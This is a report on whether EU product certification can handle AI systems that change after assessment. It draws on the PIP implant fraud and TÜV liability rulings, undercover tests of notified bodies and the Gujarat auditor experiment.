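# Product Certification and AI That Changes: Can European Conformity Assessment Handle General-Purpose AI?

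## How European product certification works and why changing AI tests it

In the European Union, a company that wants to sell a toy, a lift, a medical device or an industrial machine must first show that the product meets the EU's legal safety requirements for it, through a procedure called conformity assessment. Makers assess many products themselves, but riskier products also require a notified body, which is an inspection or certification organisation, usually a private firm, that a member state has designated for work under a particular EU law. Once the assessment is complete, the maker puts the letters CE on the product and may sell it in every member state.

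The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies the same method to some AI systems, although the method was developed for goods that leave the factory finished. An AI system may behave differently six months after its assessment, and a chat assistant built on a large language model has no single use to assess it for. Whether certification can cope with such systems depends on rules that lawmakers mostly settled before they existed.

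### From legal requirement to CE mark

EU law on protective equipment requires a climbing harness, for example, to stop a fall without braking so hard that it injures the climber. The law doesn't specify a webbing width or test load. Details like these come from a harmonised standard, which a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A harness that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

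Following the standard is voluntary, so *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), the template for most EU product laws, asks lawmakers to word the basic requirements precisely enough for an assessor to apply them when there is no standard or the maker prefers another solution. Member states and the Commission can object to a standard that does not meet the law's requirements.

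The harness maker next compiles its technical documentation, a file describing the product and the evidence that it complies. It submits the file and a sample harness to a notified body for examination. After that, a notified body either checks harnesses from the production line at intervals or audits the maker's quality management system, its documented procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products.

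The manufacturer then affixes the CE mark, declaring that the product complies and taking full responsibility for that claim. No authority awards the mark, though shoppers often take it for an official seal. Under the Decision, conformity assessment remains the manufacturer's obligation alone, on the ground that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best.

Public authorities get involved mainly after products go on sale, when each member state's market surveillance authorities can check them and order corrections or withdrawals. These authorities checked only 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 a year earlier, according to *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The briefing notes that the Commission considers this surveillance "insufficient". Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports in 2024,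 down from 203 in 2022, as the number of parcels from online orders rose sharply. Because so few products are checked afterwards, the system relies heavily on the assessment before sale.

### The New Approach and the New Legislative Framework

Until the mid-1980s, European lawmakers wrote technical detail into directives product by product, and every government had to agree to it. The European Commission calls this the "Old Approach" in its handbook on product law, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). On 7 May 1985, the Council adopted a resolution replacing it with a "new approach" to technical harmonisation, in which lawmakers would set only essential requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. In 1993 the Council added a common set of assessment procedures, divided into modules for the design phase and the production phase.

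By 2003 the Council still thought the model was good but wanted a clearer framework for assessment, accreditation and market surveillance. The rules for notified bodies also differed from one product law to the next, and experience had shown that they did not produce a uniformly high level of work. Parliament and the Council responded on 9 July 2008 with two acts. Decision 768/2008 supplies model definitions, duties and assessment procedures for lawmakers to copy into each product law. Regulation 765/2008 governs accreditation, the public control of the organisations that carry out assessments. Together they form the core of the New Legislative Framework. The European Commission also counts a 2019 regulation on market surveillance as part of the framework.

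The Decision does not bind those who draft later laws. Parliament and the Council described it as a political commitment and allowed departures where a sector needed them, such as medical devices. The product laws therefore closely resemble one another but have many exceptions, and the AI Act inherits both the similarities and the exceptions.

### Eight ways to check a product

The core of the 2008 Decision is a set of eight modules, which lawmakers match to the risk of the product. Each product law offers one or more of them, and if it offers several, the manufacturer chooses.

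| Module | Design | Sample | Production | Quality management system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: internal production control | Maker | None required | Maker | No outside check |
| B: type examination | Notified body | Notified body | Left to module C, D, E or F | No outside check |
| C: conformity to type | See B | See B | Maker | No outside check |
| D: production quality assurance | See B | See B | Maker | Notified body, for production and final testing |
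| E: product quality assurance | See B | See B | Maker | Notified body, for final inspection and testing |
| F: product verification | See B | See B | Notified body, on every item or a statistical sample | No outside check |
| G: unit verification | Notified body | None: each item stands alone | Notified body, on each item | No outside check |
| H: full quality assurance | Maker | None required | Maker | Notified body, for design, production and testing |

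Several modules have variants. In module H1, for example, the notified body examines the design as well as the quality management system. According to NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, the variants are meant to add protection for riskier products without forcing the maker into a heavier module.

Modules B to F check whether the next harness off the production line is the same as the one the notified body examined. For software, production hardly matters, because every copy of a program is identical on the day of release. The doubt is whether next year's program will be the same as today's, and an assessor can learn little about that from a sample. Module H comes closer to addressing this, because the notified body examines how the maker designs and tests its products and can therefore examine how the maker handles changes. However, an auditor can find a company's procedures in good order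 without having tried the product it sells.

### Who checks the assessors

The value of a certificate depends on the competence of the assessor that issues it, which accreditation is meant to ensure. Under Regulation 765/2008, each member state has a single national accreditation body, which works as a non-profit public authority and assesses and monitors the private assessors. The national bodies review one another through an association, the European co-operation for Accreditation.

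The national authority that designates and monitors notified bodies, called the notifying authority, then decides separately whether an assessor may work under a given EU law. The 2008 Decision makes accreditation the preferred evidence of competence, but a notifying authority may carry out its own evaluation if it gives the Commission and the other member states supporting documents. Other governments have a period in which to object, and they have good reason to look closely because a notified body, once designated, may offer its services across the Union.

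Some laws also let a manufacturer use an accredited in-house assessment body. The European Commission requires this body to do only conformity assessment and to be independent of the company's commercial, design and production departments.

An outside notified body has a different problem with independence, because the manufacturer chooses it and pays its fees. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out that critics of the Act object to its use of private assessment bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, so they have a professional stake in the system, though they also criticize how the AI Act uses it.

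In defense of the system, European Accreditation, the association that runs part of it, cites a 2022 Commission report that called the accreditation rules a solid and effective legal framework. That report assessed the design of the rules. In practice, accreditors sample an assessor's work rather than repeat each assessment, and a competent assessor can still have a commercial reason to be lenient with a customer who might leave.

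### Five ways an AI system can change after assessment

European product law already provides for design changes. The 2008 Decision requires manufacturers to have procedures that keep series production compliant and to take account of changes in design or in the standards they rely on. A company that modifies somebody else's product in a way that may affect compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. But the framework concentrates on when a product first reaches the market. Ashton reports that the Commission's evaluation identified this as a weakness in 2022 because the compliance of repaired and recycled goods might need to be reassessed later in their life.

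The rules on design changes work when a maker decides to change something, knows that it has done so and can test the result before selling it. How well AI systems meet those conditions varies widely depending on what changes.

Continued learning is what the phrase "adaptive AI" usually brings to mind. The system keeps adjusting its parameters, the numerical values set by training, using data from its operation. A fraud detector might do this as customers' spending habits shift. Nobody decides on each change or tests it beforehand. Continued learning is also the least common of the five cases in current general-purpose systems. A large language model's parameters normally stay fixed between releases, and developers who use conversations with users for training generally use them to train a later model.

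Developers of large language models release new versions every few months and eventually withdraw the old ones, so a company that has built a recruitment tool on a rented model may have to move to another. This kind of change is the most familiar in product law, because there is a decision, a release date and an opportunity to test. But while a manufacturer that alters a harness buckle can retest that part, a new model may behave differently on every task at once, and results from the previous version are weak evidence about the next.

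Changes to instructions or tools are even more frequent, and harder to see from outside. A provider can rewrite a chat assistant's standing instructions in an afternoon. It may also add a tool, such as access to a mailbox or a payment service, that lets the assistant take actions as well as write. Some assistants keep notes on their users and consult them later, so two customers who started with the same product gradually end up with different ones. None of this changes the underlying model, so an assessor who examined only the model would miss these changes.

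Changes in its surroundings affect every AI system in use, even if nobody has modified the system itself. Suppose a provider tests a tool for ranking job applications on letters that people wrote themselves, and within two years most applicants have a chatbot write theirs. The tool has not changed, but the test results no longer describe how well it works. General-purpose systems are especially exposed to such changes, because they accept almost any input and many of them read live websites. A rule triggered by a maker's decision does not apply in these cases, because the maker has not made one, and only monitoring the system in use will reveal the problem.

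The last possibility is a new use, which happens daily with general-purpose systems. For example, an employer that subscribes to a chat assistant starts using it to sort CVs. Conformity assessment is based on the intended purpose, the use for which the provider supplies a system according to its instructions, documentation and promotional material. A drill has such a purpose, but the provider of a chat assistant may state its purpose so broadly that it excludes almost nothing. The person who turns the assistant into a recruitment tool may never have heard of conformity assessment.

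### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act bans some practices and places transparency duties on others, but conformity assessment applies only to AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a toy or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and existing product law requires an outside assessment. A system is also high-risk if it is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes biometric identification, education, employment and law enforcement. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task.

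Companies that develop high-risk systems and supply them under their own names, known as providers, must meet requirements in areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. AI in regulated products is checked under the procedure that the product law already prescribes. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body.

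Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that other companies build into their products. Their developers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. No notified body examines the model, and it carries no CE mark. Developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they meet these duties, but following the code does not give them the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. A chat assistant or other system built on such a model becomes high-risk by the same two routes as any other AI system.

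The rules for high-risk AI systems do not yet apply. The original Act would have applied them from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. On 16 June 2026 Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, leaving AI in machines to machinery law.

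Parliament and the Council gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards and the alternatives to them, such as official guidance, were late. Member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act needs. The legislators also thought that starting on time would have raised compliance costs more than was justified.

Standards also arrive late in fields other than AI. The Commission estimates that an average European standard takes six years to develop. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes a Commission proposal of October 2026 to cut this to four years, which Parliament and the Council have yet to examine. Even in four years, a developer can replace its flagship language model several times.

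Under the amended Act, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the main rules apply may keep selling the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design remains unchanged. If the provider significantly changes the design after that date, it must meet all the obligations, including conformity assessment. This exemption is generous for a product that stays on sale unaltered for ten years, but it could be short for a system that depends on a language model its developer may soon retire. It also gives providers a reason to delay improvements or describe them as minor, including some that may make the system safer.

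## The PIP breast implants: a certified product that was secretly changed

An exemption for unchanged designs works only if makers are honest about what they have changed. Medical device law also depended on this honesty when Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, replaced the approved silicone gel in its breast implants with a cheaper one and kept selling them with a CE mark for more than seven years. Its notified body, the German certification group TÜV Rheinland, audited the company throughout that time without noticing the change. In the lawsuits that followed, courts ruled on how closely a notified body must check and whether patients can sue it for checking too little.

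### What TÜV had to examine

PIP hired TÜV in 1997 to assess the quality management system under which it designed, made and inspected its implants. TÜV approved the system that October and renewed its approval in October 2002, March 2004 and December 2007, according to a ruling by the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. Breast implants had meanwhile moved into class III, the highest risk class for medical devices, so PIP also had to submit the design of its silicone gel implants. It did so on 25 February 2004, and TÜV issued a design certificate less than three weeks later and a second in May 2009. Auditors from TÜV's French sister company carried out or took part in most of the audit visits.

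The procedure came from Annex II of Directive 93/42, the medical device law of the time, and closely resembles module H1 of the 2008 Decision. After approving the quality management system and the design, the notified body had to inspect the manufacturer periodically to check that it was applying the approved system. The manufacturer had to supply the relevant information and admit the inspectors. The notified body could also make unannounced visits and run tests during them, but the annex did not require either.

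TÜV's auditors therefore worked mainly with documents. They compared some of PIP's records with its written procedures, questioned some of the staff and followed selected batches through production. In TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company maintains that its task was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. Such an audit cannot show what is inside an implant unless someone opens one or compares the paperwork with evidence that the manufacturer has not prepared for the visit.

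### The substitution

The design file named a gel from Nusil, an American supplier. Criminal investigators later established that PIP began using a different gel in October 2002, the same month TÜV renewed its approval of the quality management system. The journalists Hielard and Taix (2018) describe the substitute as industrial-grade silicone, cheaper and more dangerous than the medical grade. When TÜV examined the design in early 2004, PIP had been departing from it for well over a year. It is less clear how many implants contained the substitute. The French authorities found it in many of them, but TÜV has argued that PIP used it in only part of the production.

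PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computerised records. When employees learned an audit was coming, they also hid the containers. TÜV says the design files, batch records and manufacturing instructions that PIP gave the auditors all referred to the declared gel.

But PIP did not falsify its records of purchases from Nusil, and these no longer matched its production. The purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the three previous years together. TÜV's auditors were at the factory from 24 to 26 November 2004 and checked the purchasing department. Some of them later told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit.

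TÜV's lawyers argued that the gap between gel purchases and production was much harder to spot at the time than in hindsight. PIP bought several other gels from Nusil and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much of it the year's production needed, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. This is a fair objection to expecting auditors to spot a modest shortfall, but it is weaker for a year when PIP bought none of the gel and production had risen steeply.

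### Other warning signs

The Paris appeal court found further reasons for suspicion, which the Cour de cassation (2023) set out in a separate ruling. TÜV's audits had repeatedly revealed serious departures from the approved quality management system, concerning sterilisation, complaints and reports of harm to patients. Auditors had also been unable to check a complaints database that PIP set up in February 2006. The Paris judges found that the French auditors had played down these problems and recommended keeping the certification. They also found that the French sister company had grown too close to PIP, managing its dealings with the notified body and even setting that body's fee.

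TÜV replied that PIP had corrected the faults its auditors reported. The Paris court criticised TÜV for carrying out no audit in 2005. TÜV answered that the directive set no fixed interval between audits and that its thirteen audits were 11.5 months apart on average.

Some of the other alleged signs are less convincing. The judges in Aix-en-Provence noted that American regulators had refused to approve PIP's silicone implants in 2000, but TÜV says nobody told it. The judges also cited reports of incidents involving patients, and TÜV countered with a report by the French health authorities. By TÜV's account, that report put the rupture rate from 2002 to 2007 at around 0.04%, about average for silicone implants, and showed an increase only at the end of 2009. The Cour de cassation did not need to settle these disputes, because it considered the purchasing records and the failure to act on them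 sufficient. If TÜV's figures are right, the records pointed to the substitution about five years before reports from patients did.

### Discovery and harm

Inspectors from AFSSAPS, then France's agency for the safety of health products, visited PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that the gel in many implants differed from the one in the design file. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, reports that the implants had been rupturing at an abnormal rate. TÜV suspended its certificates, and by the end of the month PIP was in liquidation. A criminal court convicted PIP's managers, and in 2016 an appeal court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison and fined him €75,000.

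PIP sold nearly a million of the implants between 2001 and 2010. The usual estimate is that about 400,000 women received them, most in Latin America. *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*, an account by British barristers at Crown Office Chambers, puts the number in the United Kingdom at 47,000.

The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they might rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. More than half of the 30,000 affected women in France did so. In 2015 the French health authorities counted 7,500 women who had had an adverse event, such as a faulty implant, leaking gel, infection or inflammation. Women with other makers' implants also have complications, so the figure alone does not show how many cases the substituted gel caused. Crown Office Chambers reports that PIP implants rupture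 more often than others. Many women whose implants have not ruptured still do not know which gel their implants contain, and the French courts have awarded compensation for that anxiety.

### The Schmitt judgment

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the substitution if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. An appeal court in Zweibrücken ruled against her in 2014, finding that TÜV's announced visits were sufficient. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what Directive 93/42 required.

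In *Schmitt*, case C-219/15, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 16 February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But it had to take every step necessary to meet its obligations under the directive if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The law firm Bristows notes that the judges allowed notified bodies some discretion over how to do their work, subject to a general duty of due diligence.

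The court also held that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect the people who receive the devices. Each country's law decides whether a patient can claim damages from a careless notified body, but it must not treat such claims worse than comparable domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) says the judgment "offers some comfort for notified bodies"; one of the chambers' barristers had represented TÜV.

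Making the duty to investigate depend on evidence is a problem because finding the evidence often takes an investigation. A notified body that looked at very little would seldom have a reason to look further. Much therefore depends on what counts as evidence, particularly whether it includes discrepancies between documents that the auditors had but did not compare.

### Germany and France reach different results

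In *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the Bundesgerichtshof applied the Court of Justice's interpretation and dismissed Schmitt's appeal as unfounded. In a later case, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020) held that patients could not rely on the contract between PIP and TÜV, although German law sometimes extends a contract's protection to outsiders. The court dealt separately with liability for breaching a law meant to protect others, so the ruling on contract does not by itself exclude every claim a German patient might bring.

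The French courts took longer and disagreed with one another:

| Date | Court | Ruling on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable to distributors and patients |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault; overturns the 2013 ruling |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | Liable in further cases |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Quashes the 2015 ruling and orders a retrial in Paris |
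| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Not at fault |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | At fault; answerable for implants from April 2001 |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | At fault from 1 September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirms fault in the Aix and Paris cases; sends other questions to Lyon |

Three appeal courts thus ruled three different ways on the same certifier within about four months. The Versailles judges thought TÜV had responded properly to what it knew. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence held that TÜV should have checked where PIP's raw materials came from, and that their mismatch with production called for unannounced inspections (press statement, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The court admitted the claims of 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each. Another 6,205 women could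 not bring claims because their documents did not prove they had the model TÜV had certified.

The Paris court accepted a shorter period of fault. It considered that by September 2006 there were enough signs of trouble to justify visiting PIP unannounced and examining its business records. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) emphasises that women who had received their implants before that month got nothing.

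All of these judges applied *Schmitt*, so they disagreed mostly about the evidence. The judges who found TÜV at fault relied heavily on the criminal investigation into PIP, which had reconstructed the gel purchases and recorded what the auditors said they had checked. They essentially accepted Elisabeth Schmitt's argument about invoices, which had failed in Germany.

### What the Cour de cassation decided in 2023

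The Cour de cassation issued four rulings on 25 May 2023, and TÜV and Le Quotidien du Médecin gave different, incomplete accounts of them. TÜV said that the court quashed the appeal judgments in part or in full, but did not mention that findings of fault survived. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had made TÜV's liability final and had struck down the time limit set in Paris.

In the Aix case, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. It called the discrepancy between the gel ordered and the implants produced an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. The appeal judges had reasoned that such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because employees hid the gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Simply asking Nusil about its deliveries would also have confirmed the problem.

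The court quashed the order for TÜV to pay for all the harm since April 2001, because the Aix judges had contradicted themselves. They had found that PIP changed the gel only in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed at the audit of November 2004. The Lyon appeal court therefore had to decide again what TÜV owed and to whom.

In the Paris case, the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV was at fault "at least" from September 2006. It set aside that date limit for only one claimant, the distributor J&D Medicals, which is much narrower than the press account suggests. Its reasoning could still help other claimants, because if the missing purchases of 2004 already justified a surprise visit, it is hard to see why TÜV's fault should begin two years later. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the court also quashed the Versailles ruling entirely, which revived the claims of more than 200 women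 in Sweden.

Any decision the Lyon court has since made seems to have attracted little notice, and TÜV pointed out in 2023 that the losing side could appeal again. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two 2024 rulings in which the Cour de cassation again accepted that the certifier could be liable.

TÜV has consistently described itself as a victim, and the criminal courts agreed that PIP had defrauded it. This is consistent with the finding of fault, since a certifier can be both deceived and careless. Patients have waited a long time for compensation. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) covers an award averaging €16,555 each to 13 women, almost thirteen years after the inspection that exposed PIP.

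### What carries over to AI

A certificate describes the version an assessor examined, which may not be the version people use. To change its implants secretly, PIP needed drums of another gel and employees willing to hide them. An AI provider can replace the model behind a product in minutes, and its customers may see no difference. An audit of the provider's quality management system might not reveal which version was in use that day.

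Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would have exposed PIP. Similarly, if a company sells a recruitment tool built on a rented language model, an assessor could ask the model's developer which version it has been supplying. If the company has its own copy of the model, the assessor can compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the one taken at the original assessment, which is easier than analysing silicone. However, the hash covers only the file, so it would not reveal changes to the model's instructions or tools. The old version may also be gone by the time somebody complains, whereas a laboratory can still analyse an implant years after surgery.

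The rulings on liability are harder to apply to AI. *Schmitt* interprets a directive on medical devices, which protects the people who receive them. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system is not its user, so a court would have to decide whether the AI Act's assessments exist for that person's benefit. Most of the uses listed in the Act also involve no notified body that the applicant or anyone else could sue.

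The biggest difference between PIP and AI providers is that PIP committed fraud. The rules already prohibited what it did, and clearer rules on product changes would not have stopped it. Detection was the weak point, so the European Commission recommended unannounced audits in 2013. AI providers could cheat too, but they announce many of their changes and may be unaware of others, and unannounced audits help little when nobody is hiding anything. It was also easy to say what PIP had done wrong, because using any gel other than Nusil's broke the terms of the approval. A new version of a language model may be safer than the one the assessor examined, so confirming that the model has changed does not settle whether it still complies.

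## The fake hip implant and the problem of body shopping

PIP had to hide its gel from its notified body. In 2012 reporters from the medical journal BMJ and the British newspaper the Daily Telegraph tested whether a manufacturer could get a dangerous product certified without hiding its flaws. They invented an artificial hip, stated its main flaw in the application papers and looked for a notified body that would certify it.

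Body shopping is a manufacturer's search for the notified body that will approve its product most easily. It requires only that manufacturers can choose their assessor and that some assessors are less strict than others, so it can happen without fraud or bribery.

### The Changi hip

The reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese company. Their product, the Changi TMH (total metal hip), was based on a real metal-on-metal hip that had been recalled worldwide. In these hips, a metal ball rubs against a metal socket, and debris can wear off into the surrounding tissue. In the Changi dossier, the reporters acknowledged that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. According to the BMJ's press release, published by Medical Xpress as *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the reporters presented the hip to 14 notified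 bodies in five countries. More than 70 bodies were certifying medical devices at the time.

Staff at EVPU, a notified body in Slovakia, told the reporters on hidden camera that its price was good and its work "very fast". The reporters then paid EVPU to review their application, and it provisionally approved the design, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' article *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants*. EVPU also offered to "cross the line" and advise the company whose product it was assessing, which European law forbids. Newcastle University's news item *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* mentions a second provisional approval, from a body in the Czech Republic whose fee depended on whether the product passed.

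Elsewhere the reporters mostly collected quotes and sales talk. Quoted prices for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000, plus charges for annual checks, and the bodies competed on price, speed and success rates. An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, said it was on the side of manufacturers and "not on the side of patients". A Turkish assessor called certification a "money making business". Only a few bodies said they would insist on a clinical study, and many could not explain what such a study should involve. *Deborah Cohen, BMJ investigator*, a summary on the patients' news site Mesh Medical Device News Desk, reports that four of the 14 bodies raised concerns about the implant.

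The search eventually led to Seoul. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes a meeting there with a company that called itself ITC's exclusive partner and claimed more than 1,000 clients. Its staff said they could effectively guarantee access to the European market for the hip. The BMJ found three legally separate companies under one umbrella organisation. One did notified body work, and the other two sold advice to manufacturers.

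Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that one assessor, EVPU, declined to comment and another, ITC, said it had obeyed the law. The Telegraph had accused an executive at the Budapest office of SGS, a large inspection company, of explaining how to market the Chinese hip as a European product. SGS answered that discussing own-brand labelling was a proper way to understand a client's needs, and that it would have found the hip's problems in its technical review and refused the CE mark.

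Hungary's health authority investigated the bodies in its own country and cleared them. It found that they had known the risks of metal hips and had issued no certificate, contract or even offer, because the reporters supplied too little data (Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*). This is a good answer to the charge that Hungarian bodies were about to certify the hip, but a weaker one to the complaint about sales advice, which an assessor can give without signing anything.

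Team-NB, the European association of medical notified bodies, responded in *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* (2015) that the system was sound but needed better implementation. It pointed out that the number of notified bodies had almost doubled as the EU expanded. Team-NB's members had agreed in October 2012 to make a voluntary code of conduct compulsory for themselves.

The investigation did not measure how often notified bodies approve dangerous implants, because the reporters chose which bodies to visit, most of the conversations took place before any technical review, and nobody issued a final certificate. SGS may be right that its reviewers would have been stricter than its sales staff. EVPU's approval is harder to dismiss, because its reviewers had seen the test results, and a manufacturer shopping for a certificate needs only one body that will approve its product.

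### The mandarin net

A second test helped to inspire the Implant Files, ICIJ's investigation of the medical device industry, which came out in November 2018. The test is usually associated with that investigation but took place four years earlier. Jet Schouten, a journalist on the Dutch consumer programme *Radar*, had heard from women injured by vaginal mesh, a plastic implant that supports organs after a prolapse. Her team cut up the net from a bag of mandarins, photographed it and presented it as a new mesh from an invented company. The people the team secretly filmed saw no problem with selling it, Schouten says in ICIJ's *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed* (2023).

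TÜV Austria, one of the assessors, disputes this. Its *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar'* (2014) says the company had only reviewed the paperwork and had raised 14 objections, which the programme never mentioned. The risk management file was missing, as was the document showing that the mesh met the law's basic requirements. TÜV Austria had quoted at least 80 hours' work for a full assessment, which *Radar* never commissioned, and had asked several times for a sample without receiving one. French manufacturers made the same point in 2018, saying in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *La réplique des fabricants* that the net never had a CE mark.

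They are right about that, so the mandarin net is much weaker evidence than the Changi hip. In the broadcast, however, TÜV Austria's expert said that only one product file in 250 failed. The company explained that assessors find faults, manufacturers correct them and the process continues, so the single failure was a manufacturer that gave up. A Hungarian body had similarly told the BMJ's reporters that clients rarely failed, "if ever". We would expect a low failure rate both from assessors who make manufacturers improve their products and from assessors who approve almost anything, so we cannot tell them apart by the rate alone.

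BSI, a large British certifier that *Radar* had also filmed, complained that the programme had used less than three minutes of a three-day training course. It also made the most useful admission, saying it had learned from clients who had moved to it from other notified bodies that a few bodies applied the requirements inconsistently (Radar's *Reactie*). BSI had a commercial interest in saying so, but it was also well placed to know.

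### Why an assessor might be lenient

A manufacturer chooses its own notified body, and a certificate from any of them gives access to the same market. The CE mark doesn't show hospitals and patients how thorough the check was. ICIJ's *Medical Devices Harm Patients Worldwide As Governments Fail On Safety* notes that most notified bodies are exempt from the laws that make government agencies publish records of device approvals. A manufacturer therefore gains little reputation by choosing a strict notified body, and may lose months of sales.

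The notified body earns its income from fees, including those for the audits that follow the first certificate. If it refuses a product or demands an expensive clinical study, the manufacturer can take the product and the later fees elsewhere. Even the possibility of losing the client gives the assessor a reason to interpret a doubtful test result generously. The loss of income would be immediate and fairly certain, while the consequences of approving a bad implant may never reach the notified body, and usually take years if they do.

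Most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the contract. Jürgen Thoma, a German engineer, received an all-metal hip in 2005. Its manufacturer, Zimmer, had got it certified two years earlier by arguing that the design resembled existing products, without supplying clinical evidence that it was safe. Surgeons had to replace the hip in 2009 and found infected, softened bone. After an eight-year lawsuit, Thoma won €25,000 from Zimmer, not from a notified body. Zimmer appealed, denying that the hip was defective.

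Notified bodies also have reasons to be strict. They can lose their designation, and the French PIP rulings show that they may also have to compensate patients. Manufacturers with valuable brands may prefer an assessor that will catch a mistake before it injures anyone. Undercover visits to selected companies can't show whether these pressures outweigh the fear of losing clients.

### A field experiment in Gujarat

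The best evidence on the question comes from a different industry. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, selected at random, and left it in place at the rest for comparison.

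| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | By random assignment |
| Payment | By the plant, at a negotiated price | From a central pool, at a flat rate |
| Repeat measurements | Only for research, near the end | Unannounced, with a 20% chance for each reading |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay linked to accuracy from the second year |

Independent technical agencies repeated the measurements at the same plants, usually within a couple of weeks, testing for the same pollutants at the same places. Near the end of the second year, they did the same at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

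Under the ordinary system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many were just under the limit, where they would look plausible. In a research summary, Duflo and colleagues add that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Some auditors had probably not measured anything, since plants often paid less for an audit than the readings would have cost.

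The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It also raised the pollution levels that auditors reported by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing at least half of the average gap between reported and true levels. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement came from changed incentives rather than from better auditors joining the reformed scheme.

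The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if an honest report reached the regulator.

Gujarat already had rules for auditors that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But none of these rules changed who chose and paid the auditor, and the regulator rarely followed up on the reports.

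The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment, or how much either would achieve without the repeat checks. The researchers have some evidence that rewarding accuracy helped in the second year, but it does not come from a randomized comparison. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors or countries.

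The findings are also hard to apply to notified bodies because their decisions are harder to check. An emission reading has a correct value that a second visitor can verify, but two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a file contains enough evidence of safety. Notified bodies are supervised more closely than Gujarat's auditors were, and they charge much more. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can mislead regulators on a large scale and that changing the incentives can stop much of it, but it does not measure how lenient Europe's notified bodies are.

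### Fewer notified bodies and longer waits

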